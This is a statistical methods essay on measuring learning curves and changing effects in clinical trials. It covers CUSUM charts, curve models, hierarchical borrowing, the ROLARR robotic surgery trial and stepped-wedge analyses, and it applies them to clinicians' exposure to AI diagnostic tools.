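### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps the cases in order and doesn't require a cut. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 to detect small shifts in a factory's output. To chart an endoscopist's adenoma detection, choose a target rate, such as the European minimum of 25%. Score each colonoscopy 1 if she finds an adenoma and 0 if she doesn't, subtract the target, and add the result to a running total:

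*S*ₙ = *S*ₙ₋₁ + (*x*ₙ – 0.25), starting from *S*₀ = 0

Each colonoscopy with an adenoma therefore adds 0.75, and each one without subtracts 0.25. Here are ten invented cases:

| Colonoscopy | Adenoma found? | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | –0.25 | –0.25 |
| 2 | No | –0.25 | –0.50 |
| 3 | No | –0.25 | –0.75 |
| 4 | No | –0.25 | –1.00 |
| 5 | Yes | +0.75 | –0.25 |
| 6 | No | –0.25 | –0.50 |
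| 7 | Yes | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 8 | No | –0.25 | 0.00 |
| 9 | Yes | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 10 | No | –0.25 | +0.50 |

The slope of the line over any stretch is the detection rate in that stretch minus the target. Over the first four cases, the total falls by 0.25 per case, so the detection rate is 25 percentage points below the target, or 0%. Over the last six cases, the total rises from –1.00 to +0.50, which is 0.25 per case, so the rate is 25 percentage points above the target, or 50%.

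The height of the line matters much less, and a rising line doesn't mean that the doctor is improving. If a doctor has always found adenomas in 35% of patients, the line rises by 0.1 per case indefinitely. Learning would appear as a bend, where the line turns from falling to rising or starts to climb faster. Surgeons usually chart failures instead of successes, so a rising line means poor results. In *Learning curve in pipeline embolization device*, for example, the line goes up when major complications exceed a target of 15%.

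Chance can also bend the line. A doctor whose true rate is exactly 25% has a 32% chance of finding nothing in her first four patients. After *n* cases, her total typically lies about 0.43 × √*n* from zero, which is 1.4 after 10 cases and 4.3 after 100, so the bend in the table could easily be luck. A variant called the learning-curve CUSUM (LC-CUSUM) adds a decision rule, which assumes the trainee is not yet competent and signals when her score crosses a limit. *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning* applied it to trainees learning to choose the size of hip implants. The researchers defined a 15% failure rate as acceptable and a 30% rate as unacceptable, then set the limit using 10,000 simulated series of 120 procedures. With that limit, a trainee with a true failure rate of 15% had a 94% chance of triggering the signal.

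Bouché and colleagues rate the LC-CUSUM among the most robust methods, partly because it makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. However, it tests only whether the trainee has reached the standard. An ordinary CUSUM is better suited to detecting a later decline, which is how the Japanese deskilling study used it.

A fixed target also ignores differences between patients. Suppose an endoscopist's next 20 patients are all under 60 and she finds adenomas in three, about the rate for that age group in the Polish deskilling study. Her total against the 25% target falls by 2, as if she had become worse. A risk-adjusted chart subtracts each patient's expected rate instead, so her total barely moves. *Surgeon experience and patient selection influence the learning curve* describes what can happen without such adjustment. One of the three surgeons it followed, who were all learning to repair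 hernias with a robot, seemed to level off early, but that surgeon's operating times rose again whenever harder cases came.

### A target taken from the same data

Many surgical studies chart operating time with the surgeon's own average as the target. The chart rises while operations take longer than average and falls once they are shorter, so it forms an arch. Researchers often take the top of the arch as the point when the surgeon became proficient, but it marks only the case at which she reached her average.

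Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CUSUM learning curves*, used the logs of surgical robots to show that the peak of a CUSUM curve depends on how many cases are charted. They grouped 1,486 hernia surgeons by how quickly each had completed 20 operations. The groups' curves peaked between cases 14 and 20 when they charted each surgeon's first 50 cases, and between cases 29 and 39 when they charted the same surgeons' first 100. Prostate operations and cancer-related womb operations showed the same pattern. Lin and colleagues work for Intuitive Surgical, which makes the robots, but the problem follows from the arithmetic. The curve peaks when a surgeon's operating time reaches her average for the series. If her time fell by the same amount with every case, that would always happen halfway through, at case 25 of 50 or case 50 of 100.

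Rakovich, Woodall and Steiner (2022), in *Comment on the CUSUM surgical learning curve analysis in Dimitrovska et al*, criticised a study of lung surgery that divided an arch-shaped CUSUM chart into phases of learning, competence and experience. They note that any steady fall in operating time produces an arch, and that adding 30 minutes to every operation would leave the chart unchanged. They recommend fitting a statistical model to the operating times themselves.

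### Four curves

Papachristofi and colleagues compared the four formulas below. In each, *x* is the number of cases and α, β and γ are numbers that the researcher estimates from the data. We can compare the curves using a hypothetical radiologist who takes 60 seconds to read her first film with an AI tool and 40 seconds to read one after 100 films. The power and exponential curves also need a plateau, which we set at 35 seconds.

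| Curve | Formula | After 20 films | After 100 films | After 1,000 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | α + β*x* | 56 s | 40 s | –140 s |
| Logarithmic | α + β log(*x* + 1) | 47 s | 40 s | 30 s |
| Power | α + β(*x* + 1)^(–γ) | 44 s | 40 s | 37 s |
| Exponential | α + β exp(–γ*x*) | 53 s | 40 s | 35 s |

All four curves agree at the start and after 100 films but differ in between, and they differ most beyond the data. The linear curve eventually predicts a negative reading time. The logarithmic curve falls more and more slowly but has no plateau. The power and exponential curves both approach the plateau α. On the exponential curve, the radiologist closes a constant share of the remaining gap with each film (here 1.6%), as the endoscopist did (2%). On the power curve, she improves very quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

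The straight line was the most common curve that Ramsay and colleagues found in the literature. They suspect that many of the series described by a straight line were too short to include the plateau.

A learning curve fitted directly to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome can give values below 0% or above 100%. Researchers therefore fit the curve to the log odds, log(*p* / (1 – *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the outcome. For example, a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and log odds of –2.2. Any value on this scale converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%.

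Papachristofi and colleagues fitted all four curves to deaths after the lung-artery operation described earlier and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit and few parameters. The linear and logarithmic curves scored best, but both imply that deaths eventually fall to about zero, which is implausible for such a dangerous operation. The power curve has a plateau, but for one surgeon it gave a final death rate of less than one in 100 million. The researchers chose the exponential curve because its final death rates for the three surgeons, 6.7%, 3.5% and 1.8%, were close to the range that experts had suggested. Deaths were too few and the series too short to choose a curve from the data alone.

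### Estimating where learning ends

To get a definite case number for the end of learning, Papachristofi and colleagues joined two phases at a case τ, which the model estimates along with everything else. For a patient of average age, the log odds of death at case *x* are

- β × exp(–γ(τ – *x*)) before case τ;
- β from case τ onwards.

The value β sets the plateau, and γ sets how quickly the surgeon approaches it. For the third surgeon, β was –4.0, γ was 0.12 and τ was 21. Converting β to a probability gives a death rate of 1.8% from the 21st case on. The model also adjusted for age, and each additional year raised the odds of death by about 10%.

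The estimate of 21 cases is far less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 20.1 to 21.9 suggests. This surgeon did about 147 of the 727 operations. The fitted curve implies roughly five deaths in this surgeon's first 21 operations and two or three in the other 126. The interval for the plateau death rate runs from 0.5% to 6.6%. The interval for γ just includes zero. If γ were zero, there would be no learning, and the case number at which learning ended would have no meaning. The BIC only slightly favoured the two-phase model over a plain exponential.

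Results for the other two surgeons show how sensitive the method can be. A computer fits the model by starting from a guess and improving it step by step. For the second surgeon, starting guesses of 200 to 220 cases gave estimates close to those values, while lower guesses gave about 125, which fitted better. Papachristofi and colleagues chose 125 and think the later change occurred because this surgeon took over the high-risk cases when the third surgeon joined.

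For the first surgeon, the fitting procedure gave two different sets of estimates depending on its starting values. His four-year break probably split his record into two learning periods, neither long enough to show a plateau. A model with separate phases for learning, relearning and stable performance might have described his record better, but there was too little data to fit one.

### Why cases should be grouped by clinician

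A study of one surgeon can't show how other surgeons learn, so researchers often combine data from several. If they put all the cases in one series, differences between people can look like a learning curve, as may have happened in the Australian ultrasound study. For example, five endoscopists might always find adenomas in 35% of patients, and five others in 25%. If the second five stop using the software after 50 cases each, the pooled rate rises from 30% in the first 50 cases to 35% afterwards, although nobody improved.

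Researchers who studied prostate surgery checked for this false trend by repeating their analysis with only those surgeons who had completed at least 100 cases, as *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* describes. This removes the false trend, but the results then apply only to surgeons who persisted.

When new surgeons join a hospital, a pooled chart of operating times can wrongly suggest that the hospital has lost skill. In *Institutional proficiency and learning curves in robotic-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*, one hospital's chart rose and fell as its first surgeon learned, then rose again when new surgeons joined.

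Cases from one clinician also tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 colonoscopies by ten doctors carry less information than 1,000 by 1,000 doctors. Suppose that each doctor does 100 and that differences between doctors account for 5% of the variation in results. For estimating the average detection rate, the 1,000 cases are then worth only about

1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 168 independent ones

A hierarchical model deals with both problems by giving each clinician her own curve and describing how the curves vary. In an exponential version, clinician *i* has an expected performance after *x* cases of

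*A*ᵢ – *B*ᵢ × exp(–*x* / *C*ᵢ)

where *A*ᵢ is her plateau, *B*ᵢ is how far below it she starts, and *C*ᵢ is the number of cases in which she closes about 63% of the gap. The model then assumes that the plateaus of all the clinicians scatter around a group average by an amount it estimates from the data, and likewise for the other two quantities. Clinicians who stop early no longer distort the trend as they do in a pooled series, because the model compares each person's later cases with her own earlier ones. Researchers can add a level for hospitals, which Ramsay and colleagues recommend because individuals and institutions learn together.

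*Statistical evaluation of learning curve effects in surgical trials* proposed Bayesian hierarchical models, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it as results come in. These models remain uncommon in this literature, and only one of the 272 studies in the 2000 review had fitted a comparable one.

### Borrowing strength from other clinicians

A new user's own results are too few to describe a whole curve. In a hierarchical model, her estimate therefore combines her results with those of other users, which statisticians call borrowing strength. A detection rate shows how the combination works. Let *V* be the variance of true rates between doctors, and let *v* be the chance variance of a single case. The weight on her own results after *n* cases is

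*w* = *V* / (*V* + *v* / *n*)

and the rest of the weight goes to the group average. Suppose that doctors average 35% and that their true rates have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 8 points. Then *V* is 8 × 8 = 64, and *v* is 35 × 65 = 2,275. A new user who finds adenomas in half of her patients would get these estimates:

| Cases so far | Her own rate | Weight on her own results | Combined estimate |
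|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.22 | 38% |
| 40 | 50% | 0.53 | 43% |
| 400 | 50% | 0.92 | 49% |

The model attributes most of a surgeon's apparent talent to chance after ten cases, but after 400 its estimate of her skill depends largely on her own results. It estimates the plateau and rate of a learning curve in the same way, so for a user with 20 cases, the later part of the curve is based almost entirely on other people's data.

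The accuracy of the estimate depends on how similar those people are to the clinicians being studied. If they were enthusiastic specialists in a pilot study, their curves may be a poor guide to how a general hospital's staff learn. Three surgeons are also too few to show how much surgeons vary, so the model can't reliably estimate how much to borrow from the others' data.

Researchers who lack data can ask clinicians what they expect. Cook, Ramsay and colleagues (2012), in *A Questionnaire Elicitation of Surgeons' Belief about Learning within a Surgical Trial*, surveyed surgeons about open and keyhole versions of the same repair. The surgeons' median estimate was that it takes 17 operations to become proficient at the open repair and 35 at the keyhole one. They also expected keyhole operating time to fall from 145 minutes to 79. Such estimates could set the starting range in a Bayesian model.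 For AI tools, they would be most useful for questions such as how long it takes to get used to the display. Clinicians have no direct way of knowing how many of the software's errors they accept, so their guesses about complacency deserve much less weight.

### What to count as exposure to an AI tool

Surgical studies usually measure experience by counting operations. In ROLARR, a trial of robotic surgery, surgeons were asked every three months how many operations they had done, including those outside the trial (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018, *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*). AI software can log every case automatically, which should be more accurate than memory, provided the log identifies the user.

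It is harder to decide which count to put on the learning curve's horizontal axis. Getting used to a display probably depends on the number of cases. Learning which alerts to trust depends on the number of alerts, which were rare in the German screening study. Complacency may depend on how long the tool has gone without a visible error, and deskilling may depend on how much work the clinician still does unaided. An update to the tool can reset some of these counts but not others.

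A model can include several counts at once, but it can separate their effects only if the counts don't vary together. If every doctor does 40 colonoscopies a month, months and cases are the same information in different units. A model can separate the two if doctors do cases at different rates, but those doctors may also differ in other ways. The hernia surgeons who reached 20 robotic cases within 13 weeks were faster than the others from their first operation, and Lin and colleagues suspect that these surgeons had more experience with other techniques.

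### Which outcome to plot

The time to plateau also depends on the outcome. *Transition from laparoscopic to robotic hepatectomy* charted 100 consecutive robotic liver operations, adjusting for risk. Operating time and blood loss improved within the first 20 to 30 cases, but complications dropped only from case 93. That drop is based on the final eight operations, so it is weak evidence of when complications improved. Still, a study that stopped at case 60 would have shown a completed learning curve before complications, the most important outcome, had changed.

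For clinical AI, speed is the easiest outcome to plot, but it is ambiguous. Reading times also need a suitable model, because most are short and a few are very long. *Risk-Adjusted learning curve assessment using comparative probability metrics* (Ahmadi Nadi, Steiner and Stevens, 2025) presents a method for surgery times distributed this way. It estimates the probability that a trainee's time differs from a standard surgeon's by a clinically important amount, rather than testing whether the trainee has passed a threshold. The method might also suit reading times.

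The outcomes that matter most for reliance are how often clinicians act on correct advice, how often they accept wrong advice and how well they perform unaided. Each could have its own learning curve, and the curves could move in different directions. Surgical learning curves also describe performance only with the new technique, whereas the curve of an AI tool's effect depends on performance both with and without the tool.

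### Curves that rise and then fall

All four standard curves move in one direction, towards better performance. That is reasonable for a surgeon who operates regularly, but the effect of an AI tool could rise as clinicians learn to use it and then fall as they become complacent or habituated. Suppose that the number of points a tool adds to the adenoma detection rate after *x* cases is

8(1 – exp(–*x*/50)) – 5(1 – exp(–*x*/400))

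The first part is the gain from learning, which approaches 8 points, with most of it coming within 150 cases. The second is a loss that approaches 5 points but takes eight times as long to develop. These numbers are invented, and no study has yet measured such a curve in clinicians.

| Cases with the tool | Gain from learning | Loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
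| 300 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 600 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

The effect peaks at about 146 cases and eventually settles at 3 points. If a study ended at case 150, near the peak, and its researchers fitted an exponential curve with a plateau, the best fit would be close to 6.3(1 – exp(–*x*/40)). This curve stays within about 0.1 points of the true curve over those 150 cases, so the fit would look excellent. But it would predict an effect of 6.3 points after 1,000 cases, when the true effect is 3.4.

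More patients in the same study would not fix this, because the decline appears only after case 150. A hierarchical model wouldn't fix it either. If no clinician in the group had passed 150 cases, the model would use the group's data to predict a plateau for each new user that doesn't exist.

Comparing successive studies could also mislead. The endoscopist in the opening example used the tool for 120 cases in an early study, reached case 600 in the trial and case 1,080 after a year of routine use. With this effect curve, her average gain would be 4.3 points in the early study, 5.1 in the trial and 3.6 in routine use. From the first two results, the benefit would seem to be growing, although it had started to shrink soon after the trial began.

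One remedy is to let the second phase of the two-phase model slope instead of staying flat. In the example, the effect falls by about 0.3 points per 100 cases between case 150 and case 1,000, and a clear estimate of that slope would reveal the decline. Researchers would need clinicians who had done many hundreds of cases, and would have to check that they resembled those who had stopped earlier.

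The number of patients needed is a bigger obstacle. If the detection rate without the tool is 30%, a study would need about 10,000 patients with the tool and 10,000 without it at each level of exposure to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect at 1,000 cases differs from the effect at 150. That is 40,000 colonoscopies, before allowing for the grouping of patients by doctor. Fitting a single curve to all the cases would require fewer patients, but the study would still have to be very large. The VA's study included far more than 40,000 colonoscopies, but without records of use, researchers can't place its cases on such a curve.

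The clinician's response to the tool is much easier to measure. If an endoscopist acts on 90% of correct marks at her peak and 70% a year later, about 100 correct marks from each period would probably be enough to detect the change. Someone would have to review the recordings to decide which marks were correct, which is slow, but this takes hundreds of marks instead of tens of thousands of patients. It could also reveal habituation before a decline in the detection rate became clear.

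## Designing and analysing a trial while its users are still changing

If a tool's effect changes with exposure, researchers have to decide before a trial which stretch of exposure they want to know about.

### Which effect to estimate

Researchers can ask about a tool's effect while clinicians are learning to use it, once the effect has settled, or on average over a period of use. The answers can differ substantially. On the invented curve from the previous section, the gain in ADR climbs to 6 points by about 150 cases and then falls slowly towards 3.

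| Effect | Gain in ADR | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over a doctor's first 120 cases | 4.3 points | A hospital planning training and supervision for the first three months |
| Average over the first 1,080 cases | 4.4 points | A hospital deciding whether to pay for 27 months of use |
| Settled effect | 3.0 points | A guideline group or health service planning for many years |

All three figures are correct, but a guideline group that took the 4.4 points as permanent would overstate the benefit by almost half.

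Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, note that researchers can treat the effect at the end of a study as the long-term effect only if it has levelled off by then. They also warn against comparing average effects from studies of different lengths, even for the same intervention and outcome.

The average effect also depends on which clinicians take part. Suppose a tool lowers detection by 3 points for new users, makes no difference after moderate exposure, and adds 3 points for experienced users. If 70% of a trial's patients see new users and 10% see experienced ones, the average effect is −1.8 points. Swapping those two shares makes it +1.8 points.

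*Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* makes this argument about operations and criticises both of the usual solutions. Some trials admit only surgeons who have finished learning. Their results are clear but apply only to patients of expert surgeons, who may be a minority. Other trials recruit the mix of surgeons found in ordinary practice, but that mix is representative only at the time of recruitment, because surgeons gain experience with every operation.

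The paper recommends estimating the effect at each level of experience. A hospital could then apply the results to its own staff, and the estimates would not go out of date as staff gained experience. This works if clinicians who reach a given level early are similar to those who reach it later, which may not be the case. The first people to reach 100 cases with an AI tool are often enthusiasts, and their results at case 100 may not predict those of colleagues required to use it three years later.

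### ROLARR

ROLARR compared robotic with standard keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery for rectal cancer. Surgeons knew the keyhole operation well, but many of the hospitals acquired their first robot around the time they joined the trial. Corrigan and colleagues describe how the trial dealt with this difference in experience. The researchers randomly assigned 471 patients to one of the two operations, and each surgeon did both kinds. The main outcome was conversion, a switch to open surgery during the operation, which is a sign of technical difficulty. The researchers considered a halving of the odds of conversion the smallest worthwhile benefit.

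Surgeons could join only if they had done at least 30 minimally invasive operations for rectal cancer, including at least 10 keyhole and 10 robotic. The researchers estimated each surgeon's experience on the day of each operation from the surgeons' regular reports of their case numbers. The median patient had a surgeon with 91 previous keyhole operations and 50 robotic ones.

Surgeons converted 28 of 230 keyhole operations (12.2%) and 19 of 236 robotic ones (8.1%). The main analysis, which did not adjust for surgeons' experience, gave an odds ratio of 0.614 (95% confidence interval 0.311 to 1.211). The interval is compatible with a large benefit from the robot, no benefit or a modest harm.

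A second planned analysis let the odds ratio vary with the surgeon's experience. It varied noticeably with robotic experience but not with keyhole experience. The table shows the estimates for a surgeon with 45 previous keyhole operations. The last column gives the rough conversion rate implied by each odds ratio, assuming a rate of 12.2% with keyhole surgery.

| Previous robotic operations | Odds ratio, robotic against keyhole | 95% confidence interval | Rough conversion rate with the robot |
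|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.18 | 11.9% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.26 to 1.19 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 | 3.6% |

Each doubling of robotic experience roughly halved the odds ratio. Corrigan and colleagues conclude that the robot has an advantage when the surgeon has substantial experience with it, and that the main analysis compared keyhole surgery by experts with robotic surgery by surgeons who were still learning.

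The researchers randomised patients between the two operations within each surgeon's list, so the comparison at any one level of experience is reasonably fair. But they did not randomise experience, and surgeons who had done 100 robotic operations may have worked in better-equipped hospitals, or may have done so many because the robot suited them. The analysis allowed the overall conversion rate to vary between surgeons, but assumed that the robot's effect was the same for all surgeons with the same experience. The table therefore doesn't show that a surgeon who has an odds ratio of 0.97 now will have one of 0.27 after 70 more operations.

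The analysis also rests on only 47 conversions, and the interval for the effect of experience just excludes no effect. Two surgeons with a lot of robotic and little keyhole experience operated on 49 patients and converted only one. To check whether such unusual surgeons drove the result, Corrigan and colleagues left out the surgeons with the most experience of either operation, and the estimates barely changed. They also assumed that every surgeon learns at the same rate, because they could not fit a model with individual learning curves to the data.

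### Entry thresholds and run-in periods

ROLARR tried to avoid an old dispute in surgery. When a trial of stomach cancer operations found more complications with the newer technique, critics replied that the surgeons were still learning it. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* (Cook, 2009) describes this case and the usual safeguard, which is to require surgeons to have a minimum amount of experience. One trial of hernia repair admitted surgeons only after they had done 10 keyhole operations and another five under supervision.

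ROLARR's threshold of 10 robotic operations was a compromise, since a higher one would have left fewer surgeons to recruit, but it was probably too low. The robot seemed to make no difference when surgeons had done about 30 robotic operations, and a quarter of the patients had surgeons with that many or fewer. Extending the fitted curve down to 10 operations gives an odds ratio of about 3, which would mean the robot was worse, but this estimate is very rough because few patients had surgeons with so little robotic experience.

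An entry threshold is less useful for AI tools because it removes only the early part of the curve. On the invented curve, a trial that admitted endoscopists at case 150 and followed them to case 600 would report an average gain of 5.0 points, but the true gain would fall from 6.0 to 4.1 over those cases and keep falling afterwards. The trial would also leave out each endoscopist's first 150 patients.

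In a run-in period, clinicians in a trial use the tool before the researchers start counting results. Penda's induction month and the first 100 procedures at each Polish centre served this purpose. A run-in is fairly safe in surgery, where practising a new operation should do little harm to a surgeon's skill at the old one. But with AI, the clinicians who get used to the tool during the run-in often go on to treat the comparison group without it, and by then their unaided performance may have changed. Researchers who use a run-in should therefore measure unaided performance before it begins.

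The length of the run-in is also hard to set. For *Surgeons’ and methodologists’ perceptions of utilising an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design*, researchers interviewed surgeons and trial specialists about how to define an expert. One interviewee said that some people get very good after 10 operations while others take 40, and that surgeons inflate the numbers they report. Software logs can replace self-reported counts. To allow for different learning rates, researchers could end each clinician's run-in when she meets a performance standard, using a chart such as the LC-CUSUM. But clinicians who never met the standard would be left out of the trial, so its results would describe only those who learn well.

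### Randomising patients to experts

Surgical researchers can also run an expertise-based trial, in which health professionals deliver only the treatment in which they have expertise (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015, *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial*). Researchers randomise each patient to a surgeon who specialises in one operation or to a surgeon who specialises in the other. The protocol *All-arthroscopic versus mini-open repair of small or moderate-sized rotator cuff tears* traces the idea to 1980. Devereaux and colleagues revived it in 2005.

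The design aims to prevent differential expertise bias, which arises when the surgeons in a trial are more practised at one of the two operations. *What every urologist should know about surgical trials Part I* gives the example of a trial in which surgeon X, who prefers operation A, treats 70% of the patients in both groups, and surgeon Y, who prefers operation B, treats the other 30%. Suppose that the operations are equally good, and that each surgeon's complication rate is 5% with the preferred operation and 10% with the other. The trial would then find complications in

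- 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5% of patients who had operation A;
- 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5% of patients who had operation B.

Operation A looks two points better only because more patients had a surgeon who preferred it. If X did all the A operations and Y all the B operations, both rates would be 5%.

The drawback is that different people treat the two groups. If X is a better surgeon than Y, A will look better than B. Cook adds that differences between hospitals can also distort the result, because some hospitals may have experts in only one of the operations. Cook also notes that the surgeons who take part may not represent the profession.

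For an AI tool, the equivalent would be to randomise patients between clinicians who always use the tool and clinicians who never do. The second group's unaided performance would then be free of any deskilling. But clinicians who have chosen to use AI probably differ from those who have refused it, so it is better to randomise the clinicians too, as the Penda trial did. That requires a lot of them. Suppose that doctors' true adenoma detection rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier example. With ten doctors in each group, the difference between the groups' average rates has a standard error of

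8 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 3.6 points

before anyone switches the tool on. A true gain of 3 points could easily disappear in that. Measuring every doctor's rate beforehand and analysing the change from it would remove most of the problem.

### When to start

Buxton's law describes the difficulty of choosing when to test a new operation. As Cook quotes it, it is always too early for a rigorous evaluation "until suddenly it's too late". His example is keyhole gallbladder removal, which spread quickly and haphazardly. By the time of the randomised trials, much of the profession was already convinced.

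Thomas Chalmers argued in the 1970s that researchers should randomise from the first patient. If nobody knows which treatment is better, randomisation gives each patient a fair chance of getting the better one. Most surgical writers disagree, because results from an unfinished technique soon go out of date. They want a trial after the technique has settled but before most surgeons have adopted it. A large trial needs many surgeons, so it can rarely start until the technique has begun to spread, and many of them will be new to it. Waiting for the technique to settle therefore doesn't avoid the learning curve.

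A trial of an AI tool can seem too early at first and soon be too late. Developers keep updating their tools, so they can always say that the next version will be better. But opinion can also settle quickly, as the VA's decision to buy CADe for every facility shows.

One proposed solution is the tracker trial. Researchers randomise from early on, allow the technique to change, record each change and account for it in the analysis. When the technique settles, the study continues as a conventional trial. Cook reported in 2009 that nobody had yet carried out a complete tracker trial, although trials of a repair for swollen aortas had used some features of the design. The design may suit software better than surgery, because a computer can record the exact version used for every patient, whereas a surgeon may change a technique without writing it down.

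A cheaper step would be to randomise some patients in the early live evaluation. A study this small can't settle whether the tool works, but it would measure how the same clinicians perform without the tool while they are still new to it, which researchers can't measure later.

### Sites that switch in turn

Many health services that can't install a tool everywhere at once, or don't want to withhold it from some hospitals permanently, choose a stepped-wedge trial. All the sites start without the tool and switch to it one group at a time, in random order, until every site has it. Researchers can compare sites that have switched with sites that haven't, and each site before and after its switch.

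The usual analysis allows for differences between sites and for changes over time that affect all sites, but it assumes that the tool has its full effect as soon as a site switches and that this effect stays constant. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* suggests that this might be reasonable for a simple technology such as an app, while the effect of staff training may fade without repetition or grow with experience. Much of an AI tool's effect depends on the staff, although it is installed like an app.

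Kenny and colleagues worked out what the usual analysis gives when the effect does change with exposure. The result is easiest to see with two sites and three periods:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | No tool | First period with the tool | Second period with the tool |
| Site B | No tool | No tool | First period with the tool |

Let *e*₁ be the tool's effect in a site's first period of use and *e*₂ its effect in the second. Let *c* be the permanent difference between the sites. Anything that affects both sites in the same period, such as a change in referrals, cancels out when we subtract site B's result from site A's. The expected differences are

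- period 1: *D*₁ = *c*
- period 2: *D*₂ = *c* + *e*₁
- period 3: *D*₃ = *c* + *e*₂ – *e*₁

The usual analysis assumes one constant effect, θ. Under that assumption, the differences should be *c*, *c* + θ and *c*, because in period 3 both sites have the tool and its effect cancels out. Periods 1 and 3 then both estimate *c*, and the best fit takes their average:

estimate of θ = *D*₂ – (*D*₁ + *D*₃) / 2

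Substituting the true differences gives

estimate of θ = *e*₁ – (*e*₂ – *e*₁) / 2 = 1.5*e*₁ – 0.5*e*₂

The effect in the second period counts negatively. The more the tool helps experienced users, the worse it looks.

Suppose that both sites have an adenoma detection rate of 30% without the tool, and that the tool adds 1 point in the first period and 4 in the second:

| ADR | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
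|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 30% | 31% | 34% |
| Site B | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The estimate is 1 – (0 + 3) / 2 = –0.5 points, which suggests a small harm even though the tool raised detection at both sites from the day they switched. This is because site A serves as site B's comparison in period 3. Site A already had the tool, so if the tool's effect is constant, site A's 3-point rise since period 2 must be a general improvement that would have happened anyway. On that reading, the tool seems to have held site B back, because site B rose by only 1 point when it got the tool.

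If the effect falls from 4 points to 1, the estimate is 1.5 × 4 – 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 points, which is more than either site gained in any period. The true average over the two periods is 2.5 points in both examples. For AI, the overestimate is the more worrying error, because a tool whose benefit fades through habituation or complacency would appear more effective than it ever was.

### Larger trials

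These two sites are an extreme case. Kenny and colleagues prove that in a standard stepped-wedge trial, the constant-effect estimate is always a weighted sum of the effects at each length of exposure. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative. The weights depend on the number of steps, on how much sites differ, and on how many patients the researchers measure at each site. For a trial with four steps, 50 patients per site in each period and 5% of the variation in results lying between sites, their formula gives approximately these weights:

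| Period since the site switched | Weight in the estimate | Invented effect |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 5.1 points |
| Second | 0.30 | 5.0 points |
| Third | –0.08 | 4.1 points |
| Fourth | –0.18 | 3.6 points |

The last column shows the average gains on the invented rise-and-fall curve if each period covers 240 cases per doctor. An ordinary-looking trial would estimate this fading benefit at about 5.4 points, which is about a fifth more than the true average of 4.5 and higher than the gain in any single period, which never exceeds 5.1.

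Kenny and colleagues also reanalysed two real trials. One tested the removal of weekend health services from 12 Australian hospital wards. The estimated increase in patients' length of stay was about 12% when the analysis assumed a constant effect, and averaged about 26% when it let the effect change with exposure. The other trial, in Washington State, tested whether treating the sexual partners of infected patients without examining them reduced infections. Assuming a constant effect gave an odds ratio of 0.95, which slightly favoured the policy. Letting the effect change with exposure gave an average of 1.17, which slightly disfavoured it. Neither estimate differed significantly from no effect.

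The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each period of exposure and then average the estimates. In the two-site example,

*e*₁ = *D*₂ – *D*₁ and *e*₂ = *D*₂ + *D*₃ – 2*D*₁

With the rising figures above, this gives the correct effects of 1 and 4 points, but the estimates are less precise. If the three differences are equally uncertain, the standard error is twice that of the constant-effect estimate for *e*₂, and about one and a half times for the average of *e*₁ and *e*₂.

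In larger trials, the estimate for the longest exposure is the least certain, because only the first sites to switch have reached it. Researchers can make it more precise by collecting data after every site has switched. They can also assume that the effect stops changing after a certain period. In the Australian trial, this assumption narrowed the interval for the long-term increase in length of stay from 12–62% to 14–36%. But the assumption rules out a slow decline, which researchers studying complacency would want to detect.

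Researchers must also choose which treatment effect to estimate before they can calculate how many patients to recruit. *Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs with Treatment Effects* notes that this choice can strongly affect a trial's chance of detecting a benefit.

An effect may also change with the date rather than with exposure. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, show that researchers who allow for the wrong kind of change can get an estimate with the wrong sign. When the effect varies only with the date, an estimate that assumes a constant effect is fairly reliable, but one that lets the effect vary with exposure can be misleading. AI tools can produce both kinds of change, because a clinician starts learning when her site starts using the tool, while a software update may reach every site on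 the same day. Lee and colleagues do not analyse trials in which both happen. The simplest protection is to keep the software unchanged during the trial. If that isn't possible, researchers should at least record each site's version and avoid updating every site at once.

### Building exposure into an AI trial

Several of these remedies are easier to apply to AI tools than to surgery, because a software log can record the number of cases, every prompt, the clinician's response and the version in use. Researchers need each clinician's log from the day they first use the tool, even if that is before the trial.

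With a log, researchers can estimate the effect at each level of exposure, as in ROLARR. *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* points out that a trial planned for this analysis can estimate these effects more precisely without enrolling more patients. Researchers could recruit clinicians with a wide range of exposure, balance the randomisation within each level, and state in advance whether they expect the effect to rise or fall. For an AI tool, they might expect it to rise over the first 150 cases and fall afterwards. A prediction that specific is much harder to confirm by chance than a general claim that exposure matters.

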